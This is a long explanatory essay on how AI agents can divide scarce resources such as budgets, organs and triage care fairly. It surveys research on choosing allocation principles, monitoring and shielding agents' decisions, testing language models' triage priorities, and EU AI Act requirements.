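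The framework influenced how NICE, the British body that puts a price on years of health, brings social values into its decisions. But the framework rules out some reasons without choosing among the rest. *The ethical canary*, an article on setting health priorities, cites critics who say it is unclear which reasons count as relevant. "Help the sickest first" and "produce the most health" both seem to count, though they often conflict. According to *If You’re a Rawlsian, How Come You’re So Close to Utilitarianism*, Daniels himself lists this conflict among those that theories of equal opportunity are too abstract to settle.

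This gap causes more trouble for an agent than for a committee. Daniels thinks it helps a committee not to have to state principles in advance, because it can develop its reasons as real cases come up. An agent needs some rule before its first case. Its designers could try a provisional rule on past applications, publish the results and set a date for revising it. They should probably also involve more than one representative of the claimants. Daniels mentions two committees on new medical technologies, where the cardiac committee's single lay member was less effective than the cancer committee's three.

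### Learning priorities from the public

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, tried to derive an allocation principle from the views of ordinary people. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors, and an algorithm looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants. Often several sets allow the same number, and Freedman and colleagues wanted to use public opinion to choose among them.

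The researchers first asked 100 people which facts about a patient a policy ought to consider. Age came up 80 times, although the instructions had used it as an example. Health problems linked to behaviour came up 53 times, general health 44 times and dependants 18 times, so the researchers kept the first three. Another 289 people then compared every possible pair of eight imaginary patients. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and either had skin cancer in remission or had no other major health problem.

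To turn the answers into scores, Freedman and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a person chooses patient *i* over patient *j* is

*pᵢ* ÷ (*pᵢ* + *pⱼ*)

where *pᵢ* and *pⱼ* are the patients' scores. The healthy young light drinker got a score of 1, the same patient with cancer in remission got 0.236, and the old heavy drinker with cancer got 0.003. In simulations of five years, about 62% of patients found a match with or without the scores. With them, however, the top type of patient found a match nearly twice as often as the bottom type. Almost all of the change affected patients whose blood types, or whose donors' blood types, made a match hard to find.

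The researchers then replaced the scores with nearly equal ones, from 1 down to 0.993, in the same order. The matches hardly changed, so only the order had mattered. This is reassuring as long as the scores only break ties. If a planner maximised the sum of the original scores instead, it would save one healthy young light drinker over four who differed only in having had skin cancer, since 4 × 0.236 is less than 1. Yet the two scores mean only that about 81% of people would pick the first patient over one of the others. Such a score measures how widely people agree, which can differ greatly from how much they think is at stake. Freedman and colleagues considered the scores unsuitable for trading off different numbers of patients, and they did not recommend using them in a real exchange.

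People also change their answers. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) asked participants the same kidney questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. On controversial cases, they departed from their usual answer about 10–18% of the time. A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), followed 404 people over three to five sessions and found that they changed their answers 6–20% of the time, and more often when a case involved more trade-offs. One type of model for predicting participants' answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable.

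Random changes do less damage to a rule built from many people's answers, because they partly cancel out, but they still distort the scores. Suppose 95% of people really prefer one patient to another, and each answer has a 10% chance of flipping. Then 86% of the answers favour that patient, and the ratio between the two scores falls from 19 to about 6. The order of the two patients doesn't change, which is another reason to rely on the order alone.

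Changes in one direction are harder to deal with. Some participants based their choices on fewer facts in later sessions, perhaps because they were getting tired or because they had worked out what mattered to them. A list of choices can't show which, but interviews can help. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people to explain their kidney decisions. Ten described thresholds or other patterns that a simple weighted sum would miss, and four changed their minds during the conversation. Unlike a survey of choices, interviews also produce reasons, which other people can accept or reject as relevant.

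### Experts, politicians or users

*Who decides who goes first?* (Battisti and Mannelli, 2025) distinguishes choosing the allocation criteria from applying them. A doctor knows which of two patients is sicker, but this doesn't tell her whether the sicker one should come first. If every doctor set her own criteria, similar patients in the same hospital could get different treatment. A group of doctors could agree on one rule and publish it, but they would usually lack some of the legal, economic and ethical knowledge needed to justify it. A broader panel of experts could justify several conflicting rules, and nobody has given it the authority to choose among them.

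Battisti and Mannelli would therefore leave the final decision to politicians, either elected or appointed by elected officials. One option is a committee with three members from the majority and two from the minority. Experts would explain the options and identify any that were unlawful or unworkable, but would not vote. Governments already decide how to divide spending between hospitals and schools, and Battisti and Mannelli see no reason to treat the choice among patients differently.

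Battisti and Mannelli's argument fits the clinic, the school and the depot well, since dividing public money among them is ordinary politics on a small scale. It is less convincing when the same minority always loses. They rely on discrimination law and the possibility of revision to protect that minority, so a fund without either would need some other protection.

Users could also set an agent's priorities individually. This makes sense when the money belongs to the user, as when a family divides its own charity budget. For a public fund, it raises the same problem as with individual doctors, because the school's chances would depend on which official was using the agent that day.

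### Six forms of a principle

Whoever chooses the principle has to put it in a form that the agent can follow. Weights in an objective commit the agent to a fixed rate of exchange between one claimant's benefit and another's. A small change in a weight can sharply change the allocation, while a larger one may have no effect. Suppose money is divisible and the agent maximises total benefit, with extra weight on benefits to the school. At any weight from 1 to 1.24, the school gets 10 of the 80. At 1.26, the school's first part overtakes the depot's, and the school gets 30.

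A floor requires the agent to secure a minimum for every claimant before it pursues anything else. As discussed earlier, this can reduce total benefit. It can also draw help away from the people furthest below the floor. Suppose three households have 2, 8 and 9 units, the floor is 10, and the agent has 3 units to give. If its instruction is to bring as many households as possible up to the floor, it will give 2 units to the second household, 1 to the third, and none to the poorest.

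Under a strict order of priority, the agent must satisfy one group before it considers the next, however little the first group gains. If the clinic comes first, it gets its full 40, including 20 that bring a benefit of only 8. The same 20 would have brought 18 at the school and the depot. If the clinic could also use another 40 to repaint its corridors, for a total benefit of 0.4, the agent would fund the repainting and leave the school and the depot with nothing. A designer can prevent this by giving priority only to urgent needs, or by capping what the first group can receive.

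Aims can also have a strict order. Freedman and colleagues' algorithm puts the number of transplants first and the public's scores second, so in each round of matching the scores can change who is matched but not how many. With a strict order, the second aim may almost never matter. The clinic and the school tied at a total benefit of 74 when parts needed full funding, but a tie-breaking rule would no longer apply if a new estimate put one total at 74.1.

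A reserved share sets money aside for a group, whereas a floor only tops up what the group would otherwise receive. If the school would get 10 without help, a floor of 20 adds 10, but a reserve of 20 could add 20. Whoever writes the instruction also has to specify whether the agent awards the reserved money first or last, as the examples of school and visa reserves showed.

A lottery among near-equals requires the agent to ignore small differences, so someone has to define "small". Suppose claims within 3 points of each other count as equal, and three claimants have 50, 48 and 46 points. The first counts as equal to the second, and the second to the third, but the first and third are 4 points apart, so they don't count as equal. The agent can avoid this contradiction by drawing lots among everyone within 3 points of the top score, but a claimant just below the cut-off of 47 still has no chance.

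Finally, the agent may have a duty to refer some cases to a person. Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 people, 17 of whom wanted significant human oversight of AI in kidney allocation. But the designer has to specify when the agent must stop and ask. If it refers every close case, a busy official may approve whatever it suggests. If it refers only cases it is unsure about, nobody will review the mistakes it makes confidently. The agent also needs an instruction for when nobody answers, because delay can make a problem such as a clinic's leaking roof worse.

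Most real funds will need several of these forms and an order of precedence among them. For example, a budget of 80 is just enough to guarantee everyone a floor of 20 and give the clinic full priority, with 40 going to the clinic and 20 to each of the other two claimants. If the budget falls to 70, the agent can't satisfy both requirements and will need to know which one takes precedence.

### Asking a language model to be fair

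The easiest instruction to write is "divide this fairly". *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models* (Cookson, Ebadian and Shah, 2026) tested this instruction on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, using thousands of problems in which several people value a set of indivisible items differently. Its main measure of fairness was envy-freeness up to one good, or EF1. A division meets EF1 if nobody would prefer another person's bundle to their own after some single item is removed from that other bundle.

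Suppose one person values each of four items at 10 and another values each at 9. Giving all four to the first person yields the largest total, 40, but leaves the second with nothing. Giving each person two meets EF1 and yields 38. In the table, 100% for EF1 means the division fully meets the standard, and 100% for total value means no division has a larger total.

| Method | EF1 | Total value |
|---|---|---|
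| GPT-4o | 35% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% | 94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 17% | 94% |
| Algorithm maximising Nash welfare | 100% | 86% |

When asked for fairness, the models mostly pursued a large total. Describing the problem as dividing heirlooms among siblings or machines among teams made little difference. When there were exactly as many items as people, the models were more likely to give everyone one item, even if this lowered the total.

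Cookson and colleagues then tried two instructions that were more exact. The first defined EF1 as a standard of fairness and told the model to meet it. The divisions became fairer, but they were still less fair when people's total valuations differed more. The second gave the same condition as a pure mathematical problem, without mentioning fairness or allocation. GPT-4o and Gemini then met the condition about equally well however large the differences were, but Claude still favoured a higher total value. Cookson and colleagues conclude that the best way to steer a model is to give it a mathematical objective without the word "fair", because the word brings in the model's own ideas of fairness.

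That conclusion is plausible, but it rests on two of three models, all from 2024. The researchers also told the models to answer without reasoning. Giving each item to whoever values it most is easy to do in one step, while meeting EF1 takes several comparisons. Some of the apparent preference for large totals may therefore reflect the models' inability to work through those comparisons before answering. Newer models that reason first might follow the fairness wording much better.

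If a designer can write the objective as mathematics, ordinary software will solve it reliably. Cookson and colleagues suggest using the language model to interpret the situation and a conventional algorithm to make the division. For the budget of 80, the model could read the applications and estimate what each part would achieve, and the software could then calculate the shares. The model would still need an explanation in words of the formula's purpose. Without one, it has little basis for deciding what to do when the formula leaves something out, such as a fourth claimant who applies late.

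### Matching a trusted person

A designer can try to make the agent decide as a particular person would, instead of stating a principle. DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced a programme for this called In the Moment in March 2022. It concerns decisions such as battlefield triage, where two experienced leaders may reasonably choose differently (DARPA, 2022). *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) describes the aim as aligning algorithms with attributes of people whom others trust. Turek defines trust as willingness to delegate difficult decisions.

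In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues describe four attributes. Merit focus is how much someone ranks patients by their moral responsibility for the situation. Affiliation focus is how much someone favours patients connected with their own unit. Personal safety is how much someone prioritises their own safety, and "search or stay" is how readily they leave current patients to look for others.

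The researchers measured these attributes in military medical staff, most of them combat medics. They then showed each participant decisions by an AI system matched to that person, a baseline system and a deliberately mismatched one. Among the 64 participants in the results, trust rose with alignment, but the correlation was only 0.22 for single attributes and 0.23 for combinations, so alignment accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust. When participants had to choose between the aligned system and the baseline, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time. A forced choice counts a slight preference as much as a strong one, so a small difference can produce a large majority, as it did with the kidney scores.

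Participants in a related British trial learned only afterwards that they had been dealing with AI, according to UK Defence Journal's *AI tested to support battlefield medical decisions*. This should help separate their view of the decisions from their view of machines. *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, by Kitware, one of the contractors, says that the programme's second phase aims to delegate decisions without a human supervising each one.

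One simple way to align an agent with an attribute is to describe the attribute in its prompt. *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a thief and a person who tried to stop him, both hit by a car. A small model, Mistral 7B, treated the thief first because his injuries were worse. When prompted to give great weight to moral desert, it treated the other person first. Across six attributes, prompting raised the share of choices that matched the target from about 50% to between 66% and 75%, depending on the model, so at least a quarter of choices were still wrong. Two models built to judge values did better overall, at 81% and 83%, but scored only 50% on fairness.

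If the matching worked perfectly, a medic who favours her own unit would get an agent that does the same. She would probably trust it, but a wounded soldier from another unit would have no reason to. The study measured trust only among the people who delegate decisions, not among patients. By Daniels's test of relevance, another patient's membership in the medic's unit is a poor reason to give a soldier who is bleeding just as badly for treating that patient first. A commander might instead argue that treating certain soldiers first would protect everyone else, but that argument depends on the soldiers' usefulness and would apply to useful soldiers from any unit.

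Some other attributes are easier to defend, such as whether to stay with present patients or search for more. That judgment is hard, and patients on either side could accept the reasons for both answers. A designer could let users adjust such attributes while fixing affiliation at zero for everyone. Measuring affiliation would still be useful because it would show which users would otherwise pass on a bias to the agent. The same limit makes sense for the fund of 80. If the agent copied an official whose children attended the school, the clinic could not judge from that official's trust in the agent whether its own share was fair.

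### Letting agents with different ethics negotiate

If people can't agree on one principle, several agents could each argue for a different one. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) had pairs of language-model agents negotiate how to divide intensive care beds, ventilators, medicines and other supplies among eight patients. One agent could look up texts on an ethical theory. Its partner had either no particular theory or instructions to favour certain demographic groups over clinical need. Each pair exchanged proposals for three rounds, and there were 600 debates in total, covering 50 groups of patients, six theories and two kinds of partner.

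The table shows how the first agent's final proposals scored when its partner had no theory. Prioritarians give extra weight to benefits for the disadvantaged, and care ethicists stress the needs of vulnerable people. The survival score multiplies each patient's chance of survival by the share of their needs that the proposal met, then adds up the results.

| Theory given to the agent | Survival score | Inequality (Gini) | Needs met for the worst-off patient |
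|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 5.17 | 0.268 | 50% |
| Egalitarian | 5.11 | 0.264 | 67% |
| Rawlsian | 4.94 | 0.302 | 67% |
| Prioritarian | 5.54 | 0.227 | 74% |
| Care ethics | 5.40 | 0.131 | 70% |

The prioritarian agent beat three other agents on the measures that matched their own theories: the utilitarian on expected survival, the egalitarian on equality and the Rawlsian on help for the worst off. Chaki and colleagues suspect the models have a built-in leaning towards prioritarian views.

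The scoring may explain part of it. A need counts as met if the patient receives any amount, so one hour of nursing scores as well as twenty. An agent that spreads the divisible supplies thinly over everyone will do well on all three measures, whether or not this would save anyone. In any case, giving an agent a theory's texts did not reliably make it pursue the theory's goal. An explicit objective would probably have worked better, as it did for two of the models in the EF1 experiment.

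Chaki and colleagues argue that fairness emerges from negotiation, with the ethical agent partly correcting a biased partner. The Rawlsian debates give limited support for this. The Rawlsian agent's final proposals met 67% of the worst-off patient's needs against a neutral partner and 59% against a biased one, while the biased agent's met 6%. Their proposals were still far apart after three rounds, so someone would have needed a rule for choosing between them.

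The paper's title refers to Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no method of combining people's rankings can always satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. The theorem explains why no procedure will be perfect, but it doesn't show that bargaining is better than a rule chosen by an accountable body. If the clinic, the school and the depot each sent an agent to argue over the 80, the result might depend on which of them could afford the most persuasive model. A transcript would record the arguments, but nobody could tell the claimants in advance what rule they would face. Such debates may be more useful before the fund opens, when a committee can use them to find objections to a draft rule.

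## How can anyone check that the agent followed the principle?

If the agent pays the depot 50 of the 80, an auditor can't tell from the payment alone whether the agent based it on claims or on benefit. The auditor has to find out what the agent would have done in other circumstances. The best way to do that depends mainly on whether the auditor has a reliable model of the agent and its surroundings.

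### Computing the outcomes before use

When an agent follows a written policy and its designers know how the claimants' conditions change, the designers can compute the policy's results before the agent spends anything. The standard method is probabilistic model checking. The checker combines the policy with a model of those changes to produce a system that moves between states with known probabilities. It then calculates the exact chance of any event the designers specify, such as overspending, whereas simulation only estimates that chance from a sample of runs.

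Suppose the clinic's roof has a one-in-four chance of leaking each month, a repair costs 40, and a fund of 80 must last six months. Repairs will cost 60 on average, which seems affordable, but a third leak would exceed the fund. Let *q*(*m*, *k*) be the chance that this happens with *m* months to go and money left for *k* repairs. Then

*q*(*m*, *k*) = ¼ × *q*(*m* − 1, *k* − 1) + ¾ × *q*(*m* − 1, *k*)

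The checker works backwards from the end of the six months to find the chance that the plan breaks the budget. That chance is 0 if the money lasts to the end and 1 if a leak occurs when no money is left. With six months left and enough money for two repairs, the chance is 0.17, so a plan that meets its budget on average would break a hard budget about one time in six.

The same calculation gives each claimant's expected outcome if the checker adds up benefits instead of tracking failures. It can also cover conditions on a whole history, such as the school never going three months without a payment. If nobody knows how likely an event is, such as the school applying in March, the checker can report the best and worst possible results.

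Model checking becomes impractical when there are too many states. The roof example needs about 20, but the building with 1,000 components described earlier has about 10²⁰⁰⁰. Tu and colleagues call their exact method for planning fairly across differing claimants computationally prohibitive, and an exact check of a policy that responds to every claimant's condition faces the same growth in the number of states. The result also depends on the model's accuracy. If the true chance of a leak is one in three, the chance of running short is 32%, not 17%. And if the agent is a language model, nobody can list what it would do in every state.

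### Watching the decisions

A runtime monitor checks an agent while it works and needs no information about how the agent reaches its decisions. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) describes monitors that update an estimate of bias after every decision, in under a millisecond. Each estimate comes with an error bound that narrows as decisions accumulate. The monitors can track demographic parity, for example, which requires groups to have equal acceptance rates. The method assumes that the system behaves like a Markov chain, with fixed chances of moving between states, but those chances can be unknown.

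Some of these monitors give a bound that holds at all times simultaneously, while others give a weaker one that holds at any single time. An auditor who checks every day needs the first kind, because if each day's bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, at least one will probably be wrong within a year.

Monitors also need many decisions to detect bias. If an agent accepts 60 of 100 applicants from town and 50 of 100 from the villages, the gap is 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 14. With 2,500 applicants from each, the margin falls to about 3. If a fund had three claimants and made one decision a month, a monitor could detect only extreme bias before the fund closed.

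Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) point out in *FairMon* that the available monitoring tools were designed for other uses and had serious shortcomings for checking fairness. Their tool extends RTLola, a language for specifying monitors, so that an auditor can concisely write conditions such as "the chance of acceptance, given that the applicant lives in a village".

### Overruling the agent at the lowest cost

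A fairness shield can change the agent's decision, whereas a monitor only reports a problem. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a small program placed between the agent and the applicants. For each applicant, the shield receives the person's group, the agent's recommendation and a penalty for changing it, which could be higher when the agent is more confident. The shield then makes the final decision. It must bring the gap between groups within a limit by a set date, with the lowest expected penalty.

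The algorithm works backwards from that date:

1. List every possible final count of applicants and acceptances in each group. A count within the limit costs nothing, and any other count has an infinite cost.
2. Go back one applicant. For each kind of applicant who might come next, compare keeping the recommendation with changing it, including the later costs of each, and choose the cheaper.
3. Average these costs according to how likely each kind of applicant is, and repeat until the first decision.

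If *v* is the expected cost from a given point on, θ(*x*) the chance that the next applicant is of kind *x*, and *c* the cost of changing the recommendation, then

*v* = Σ θ(*x*) × min [ *v* after keeping it, *v* after changing it + *c* ]

Suppose the limit is 10 percentage points and one applicant remains. The agent has accepted six of ten townspeople and four of nine villagers, and it recommends rejecting the last villager. That would leave acceptance rates of 60% and 40%, so the shield accepts her, however large the penalty for overriding the agent. The shield may also act earlier to avoid such a situation. If changing a borderline decision now carries a penalty of 1, and waiting carries a 50% chance of having to reverse a clear-cut decision with a penalty of 5, the shield changes the borderline decision.

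The method is fast because the shield doesn't need to store the order of past decisions. For demographic parity, it needs only four counters, which track the applicants and acceptances in each group. With 100 applicants, the counters can take at most about 100 million combinations of values, compared with about 10⁹⁰ possible histories.

Cano and colleagues tested shields on four well-known datasets, including records of credit applicants and criminal defendants. Without a shield, the models exceeded the limit in 44% of cases for demographic parity and 65% for equal opportunity, which compares acceptance rates only among people who turn out to qualify. With a shield, they were always within the limit by the set date.

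Accuracy loss was below 9% for demographic parity at a limit of 10 points. For equal opportunity it varied far more, and exceeded 50% for gender in the German credit data. A likely reason is that the shield has no information about whether someone qualified until after the decision, so a guarantee that covers every possible run requires very cautious decisions.

Regular deadlines create another problem, because two fair periods can add up to an unfair total. For example, the agent might reject everyone in spring, when one villager and 99 townspeople apply, and accept everyone in autumn, when 99 villagers and one townsperson apply. Both groups have the same acceptance rate in each season, but over the year 99% of villagers and 1% of townspeople are accepted. Cano and colleagues compared three ways of handling this problem over ten periods.

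| Shield | Runs within the limit, demographic parity | Runs within the limit, equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Same shield reused in every period | 95.7% | 100% |
| Same shield, keeping each group's rate within a fixed range | 83.1% | 56.4% |
| New shield each period, based on the record so far | 100% | 100% |

Using a new shield each period worked best, though it requires more computing while the agent is running. The shield stops intervening when it cannot guarantee success, so its perfect record in these tests may not hold for every fund.

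A shield can treat similar applicants very differently, since it may do nothing for weeks and then reverse every decision of one kind. The shield in *Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) makes this change gradual by reversing decisions at random, with a probability that rises as the record moves away from the target. If an agent favours one of two companies 70% of the time and the long-run share must not exceed 60%, the shield has to reverse one in seven of the decisions in that company's favour. Because the reversals are spread out, the short-term guarantee holds only with high probability.

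None of these shields tracks spending, so accepting one more villager could exceed the budget. A designer could add a counter for spending, but this would make the calculation larger, and the designer would have to decide what happens when no decision satisfies both limits. The designer also has to be sure that the principle requires equal acceptance rates. If the principle is to help the neediest first and the villages are much poorer, a shield for demographic parity would make the agent violate that principle.

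### Testing an agent that nobody can model

The practical way to check a language model is to change one thing in the input and see whether the answer changes as the principle requires. The table shows how the awards under four rules change when the running example is altered. Awards are listed in the order clinic, school, depot, and the money is assumed to be divisible.

| Change | Proportional | Equal awards | Talmud | Largest total benefit |
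|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16, 24, 40 | 26.7 each | 20, 30, 30 | 20, 10, 50 |
| Depot claims 200, benefits unchanged | 10.7, 16, 53.3 | No change | No change | No change |
| Depot's benefits fall by 90% | No change | No change | No change | 20, 60, 0 |
| Budget rises to 120 | 24, 36, 60 | 40 each | 20, 30, 70 | 20, 50, 50 |
| Depot leaves with its award | No change | No change | No change | No change |

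These tests can settle the doubt about the depot's 50. The agent is responding to the depot's claim if the award rises when only the claim rises, and to benefit if the award falls sharply when only the benefits fall.

A tester has to know which changes in the agent's answer the principle allows. Under Voorhoeve's principle, for example, the arrival of a dying patient can change which other claims count, so a changed answer in that case need not be a mistake.

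Details that should never matter, such as names, are easier to test. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested a consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The researchers wrote 60 patient descriptions and presented each in 16 versions, varying race, sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether family or friends had played down the symptoms. The tool recommended care that was not urgent enough for 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients.

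That difference was not statistically significant, but the data were compatible with anything from 8 points in Black patients' favour to 14 points against them. A swap test of this size can miss a serious bias. Reassurance from family or friends did have a clear effect. In borderline cases, 13.3% of recommendations shifted with it, compared with 3.3% without it.

The tester should also repeat each question, since the same model can rank the same households very differently on two runs. Even if an agent passes 300 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%.

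### Recovering the priorities behind a triage decision

Wrong answers in triage can come from poor medical judgment or from the wrong priorities. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) separated the two using cases written by Ramaswamy and colleagues. In one query, they asked a model how likely a patient was to need emergency care, without mentioning costs or what would happen next. In a separate query, they asked the model what the patient should do.

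The link between the two answers is a cost ratio, which measures how bad it is to miss an emergency compared with sending someone to hospital needlessly. To keep the expected cost as low as possible, a model should refer a patient when the chance of an emergency is above

cost of a needless referral ÷ (cost of a needless referral + cost of a missed emergency)

If a missed emergency is five times as bad as a needless referral, the model should refer patients whose chance of an emergency is above 1 ÷ (1 + 5), or one sixth. For a patient with a 20% chance, the expected harm is 0.2 × 5 = 1 if she stays at home and 0.8 if she goes to hospital, so the model should refer her. At 10%, the figures are 0.5 and 0.9, so it should not.

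Yamin and colleagues also worked backward from each model's decisions, finding the threshold that best explained them given the model's own probabilities. They converted that threshold into a ratio of how heavily the model weighed one kind of error against the other. A model that starts referring patients at a probability of 25%, for example, acts as if a missed emergency were three times as bad as a needless referral. They could then compare this ratio with the one they had told the model to use. They tested six models at three levels of reasoning each, first with no stated priority and then with seven ratios from 1:100 to 100:1.

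#### What the models did by default

In the original test, ChatGPT Health caught only 48% of emergencies and needlessly sent about 10% of the other patients to hospital. According to OpenAI's documentation, its underlying model was GPT-5-mini. The three comparison models, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5, caught 94% to 100% of emergencies by default, with false alarms for 12% to 28% of other patients. All four models, including GPT-5-mini, were very good at ranking emergencies above other cases.

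When Yamin and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in needless referrals. They conclude that unstated priorities explain much of the tool's poor record. They could not test the tool itself, because that version is no longer available and OpenAI has not disclosed its instructions. Priorities also don't explain the whole record, because the tool caught fewer emergencies than decisions based on GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have caught at the same rate of needless referrals.

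The 48% also comes from 64 emergency cases that were all versions of two scenarios, an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested 128 cases of four textbook emergencies, such as stroke, and the tool missed none. Over both sets, it caught 83%. That is still worrying for a tool that people use without a doctor, but the misses suggest a weakness with illnesses that become dangerous as they develop.

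When no priority was stated, the recovered ratios differed widely between models and changed with the level of reasoning. All the models favoured catching emergencies, some moderately and some strongly. A hospital that switched models or changed a reasoning setting could therefore change its triage policy without anyone deciding to.

#### Which models followed instructions

GPT and DeepSeek models with reasoning on followed the stated ratios closely over most of the range, and GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly responded to the ratios when reasoning was off. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 moved in the right direction at every reasoning level, but by less than the instruction required, especially at extreme ratios. Results were similar when the instruction stated the threshold instead of the ratio.

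A model can pass this test and still make bad decisions about patients, because the test compares the model's decisions with its own probabilities, which may be wrong. Suppose a patient's true chance of an emergency is 30% but the model estimates 10%. Under a ratio of five to one, the model follows its instructions by not referring her. Yamin and colleagues found that most of the models' probabilities were poorly calibrated, meaning they did not match how often emergencies occurred.

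Their remedy is to have clinicians review a modest sample of local cases and choose the threshold that works best on them. Ordinary software can then apply that threshold to the model's probabilities. This corrects a model that is consistently too confident or too cautious, as long as it ranks patients well and its errors stay the same over time.

Newer models still make dangerous errors. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three of them on questions about breathing problems. Of the 50 high-risk cases given to each model, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 8%, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. Without the models' separate probability estimates, we can't tell whether they misjudged the danger or gave it too little weight.

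An auditor could apply the same method to a shared budget by asking the agent to estimate the benefit of each payment, then separately asking it to divide the 80 units. If the agent expects a benefit of 1.0 per unit at the depot and 0.8 at the school but gives the next unit to the school, it is acting as if benefit to the pupils counted at least 1.25 times as much as benefit at the depot. The auditor can compare that weight with the one in the agent's instructions.

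### When the score and the queue disagree

An agent can score every claimant correctly and still not help them in order of their scores. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) describes a small model for allocating humanitarian aid, trained and tested on a synthetic population. The model scores households by need, and a planner then decides who gets what within a budget. In a demonstration with 400,000 invented households and $12 million, the planner helped 109,650 households, but only 384 of the 1,000 with the highest scores.

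The planner ranks each possible package of aid by how much need it would relieve per dollar. Relieving the same share of a household's need counts equally whether the household has two people or eight, but it costs much more for eight. Among the top 1,000 households, the median monthly cost of basic needs was $163 for those the planner passed over and $105 for those it helped.

| Household | Rank by score | Share of basic needs unmet | Monthly cost of basic needs | Cost of aid | Benefit in the planner's units |
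|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 82% | $78.50 | $125 | 0.343 |
| B | 281 | 97% | $271.97 | No aid | – |
| C | 221,544 | 6% | $106.13 | $40 | 0.370 |

Household C needed very little, so a small payment fully met its need and counted for more than three times as much per dollar as the payment to A. An auditor who checked only the scores would have approved the system. Comparing the top of the ranking with the list of payments would have revealed the difference immediately.

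Nowak attributes the result to the objective rather than to a fault in the planner. That is right if the principle was to relieve as much need per dollar as possible, with each household counting once. If the principle was to help the neediest first, the planner broke it. Counting people instead of households would remove much of the bias against large families, though cheap cases like C would still often come before expensive ones like B.

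Nowak also tests the scores by changing one figure at a time. A better diet must never raise a household's priority, and a lower income must never reduce it. The scoring formula guarantees both, so a failure would point to an error in the data or the code. These tests would not have caught the problem with large families, because it arises after the scoring.

As a safeguard, the system is only allowed to build a queue for a person to review, and it can never reject anyone. But if the money runs out at household 109,650, everyone further down the queue gets nothing, even though no one has formally rejected them. The reviewer therefore needs to look at the households just past that point as well as those at the front.

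### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act treats many rationing systems as high-risk. The list in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* includes systems that public authorities, or organisations acting for them, use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, including health care. It also includes systems they use to grant, reduce or withdraw those benefits. A separate entry covers systems that rank emergency calls or dispatch emergency services. *Essential Services Spotlight*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, confirms that this entry includes emergency patient triage.

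High-risk systems must keep logs and allow effective human oversight. Providers must state in the technical documentation what the system is designed to optimise, which lets an auditor compare that aim with the system's behaviour. They must also look for and correct biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, the rules for the benefits and triage systems on this list apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI built into certain regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. Systems in use before the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly,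 but Modulos, a compliance software company, notes that those used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

The 2026 regulation also makes some checks easier. A monitor can't compare ethnic groups without knowing who belongs to each, and European law restricts the use of such data. Providers of high-risk systems could already use this data to detect bias in exceptional cases, under strict safeguards. The regulation extends this permission to organisations that use those systems, and expands it to cover other AI systems, such as tools that score applications for public permits.

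Small differences in purpose can take a system outside the high-risk rules. Under European Commission guidance, for example, the entry on benefits doesn't cover software that uses anonymised data to suggest suitable public services and fill in application forms, because that software supports delivery and doesn't judge eligibility. An agent that divides 80 among a clinic, a school and a depot probably falls outside the entry too, since the entry concerns the eligibility of individual people. An agent that then decided which of the clinic's patients received help would be much more likely to fall within the rules.

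### True figures and the right principle

An agent that follows its rule perfectly can still help the wrong people if its figures are inaccurate. Nowak cites Togo's Novissi programme, which used mobile phone data to find the poorest 29% of households. In a rural evaluation, it missed 53% of the households it was trying to reach. Checking that the programme paid people in the order it ranked them would not have revealed these errors.

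Missing data can have a similar effect. In three real household surveys, Nowak found correlations of 0.70 to 0.80 between AllotNet's scores and a standard measure of food consumption. In a fourth, where every income figure was an estimate, the correlation was only 0.29. Even the higher correlations are somewhat inflated, because food consumption is one of the model's inputs.

The most direct check is to visit a random sample of claimants. If inspectors visit 50 funded households and find that five had exaggerated their need, the best estimate is that 10% of all funded households did so, though the true figure could plausibly be between 3% and 22%. Inspectors also have to visit people who received nothing or never applied, because they can't find anyone the agent missed by visiting only funded households.

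Accurate figures don't determine which principle the agent should follow. An agent told to divide the 80 in proportion to claims gives the school 24, and one told to maximize total benefit gives it 10. Both can pass every test of whether they followed their instructions. If the pupils' parents think 10 is too little, they can't point to an error by the agent, so their complaint is against the people who chose the rule.
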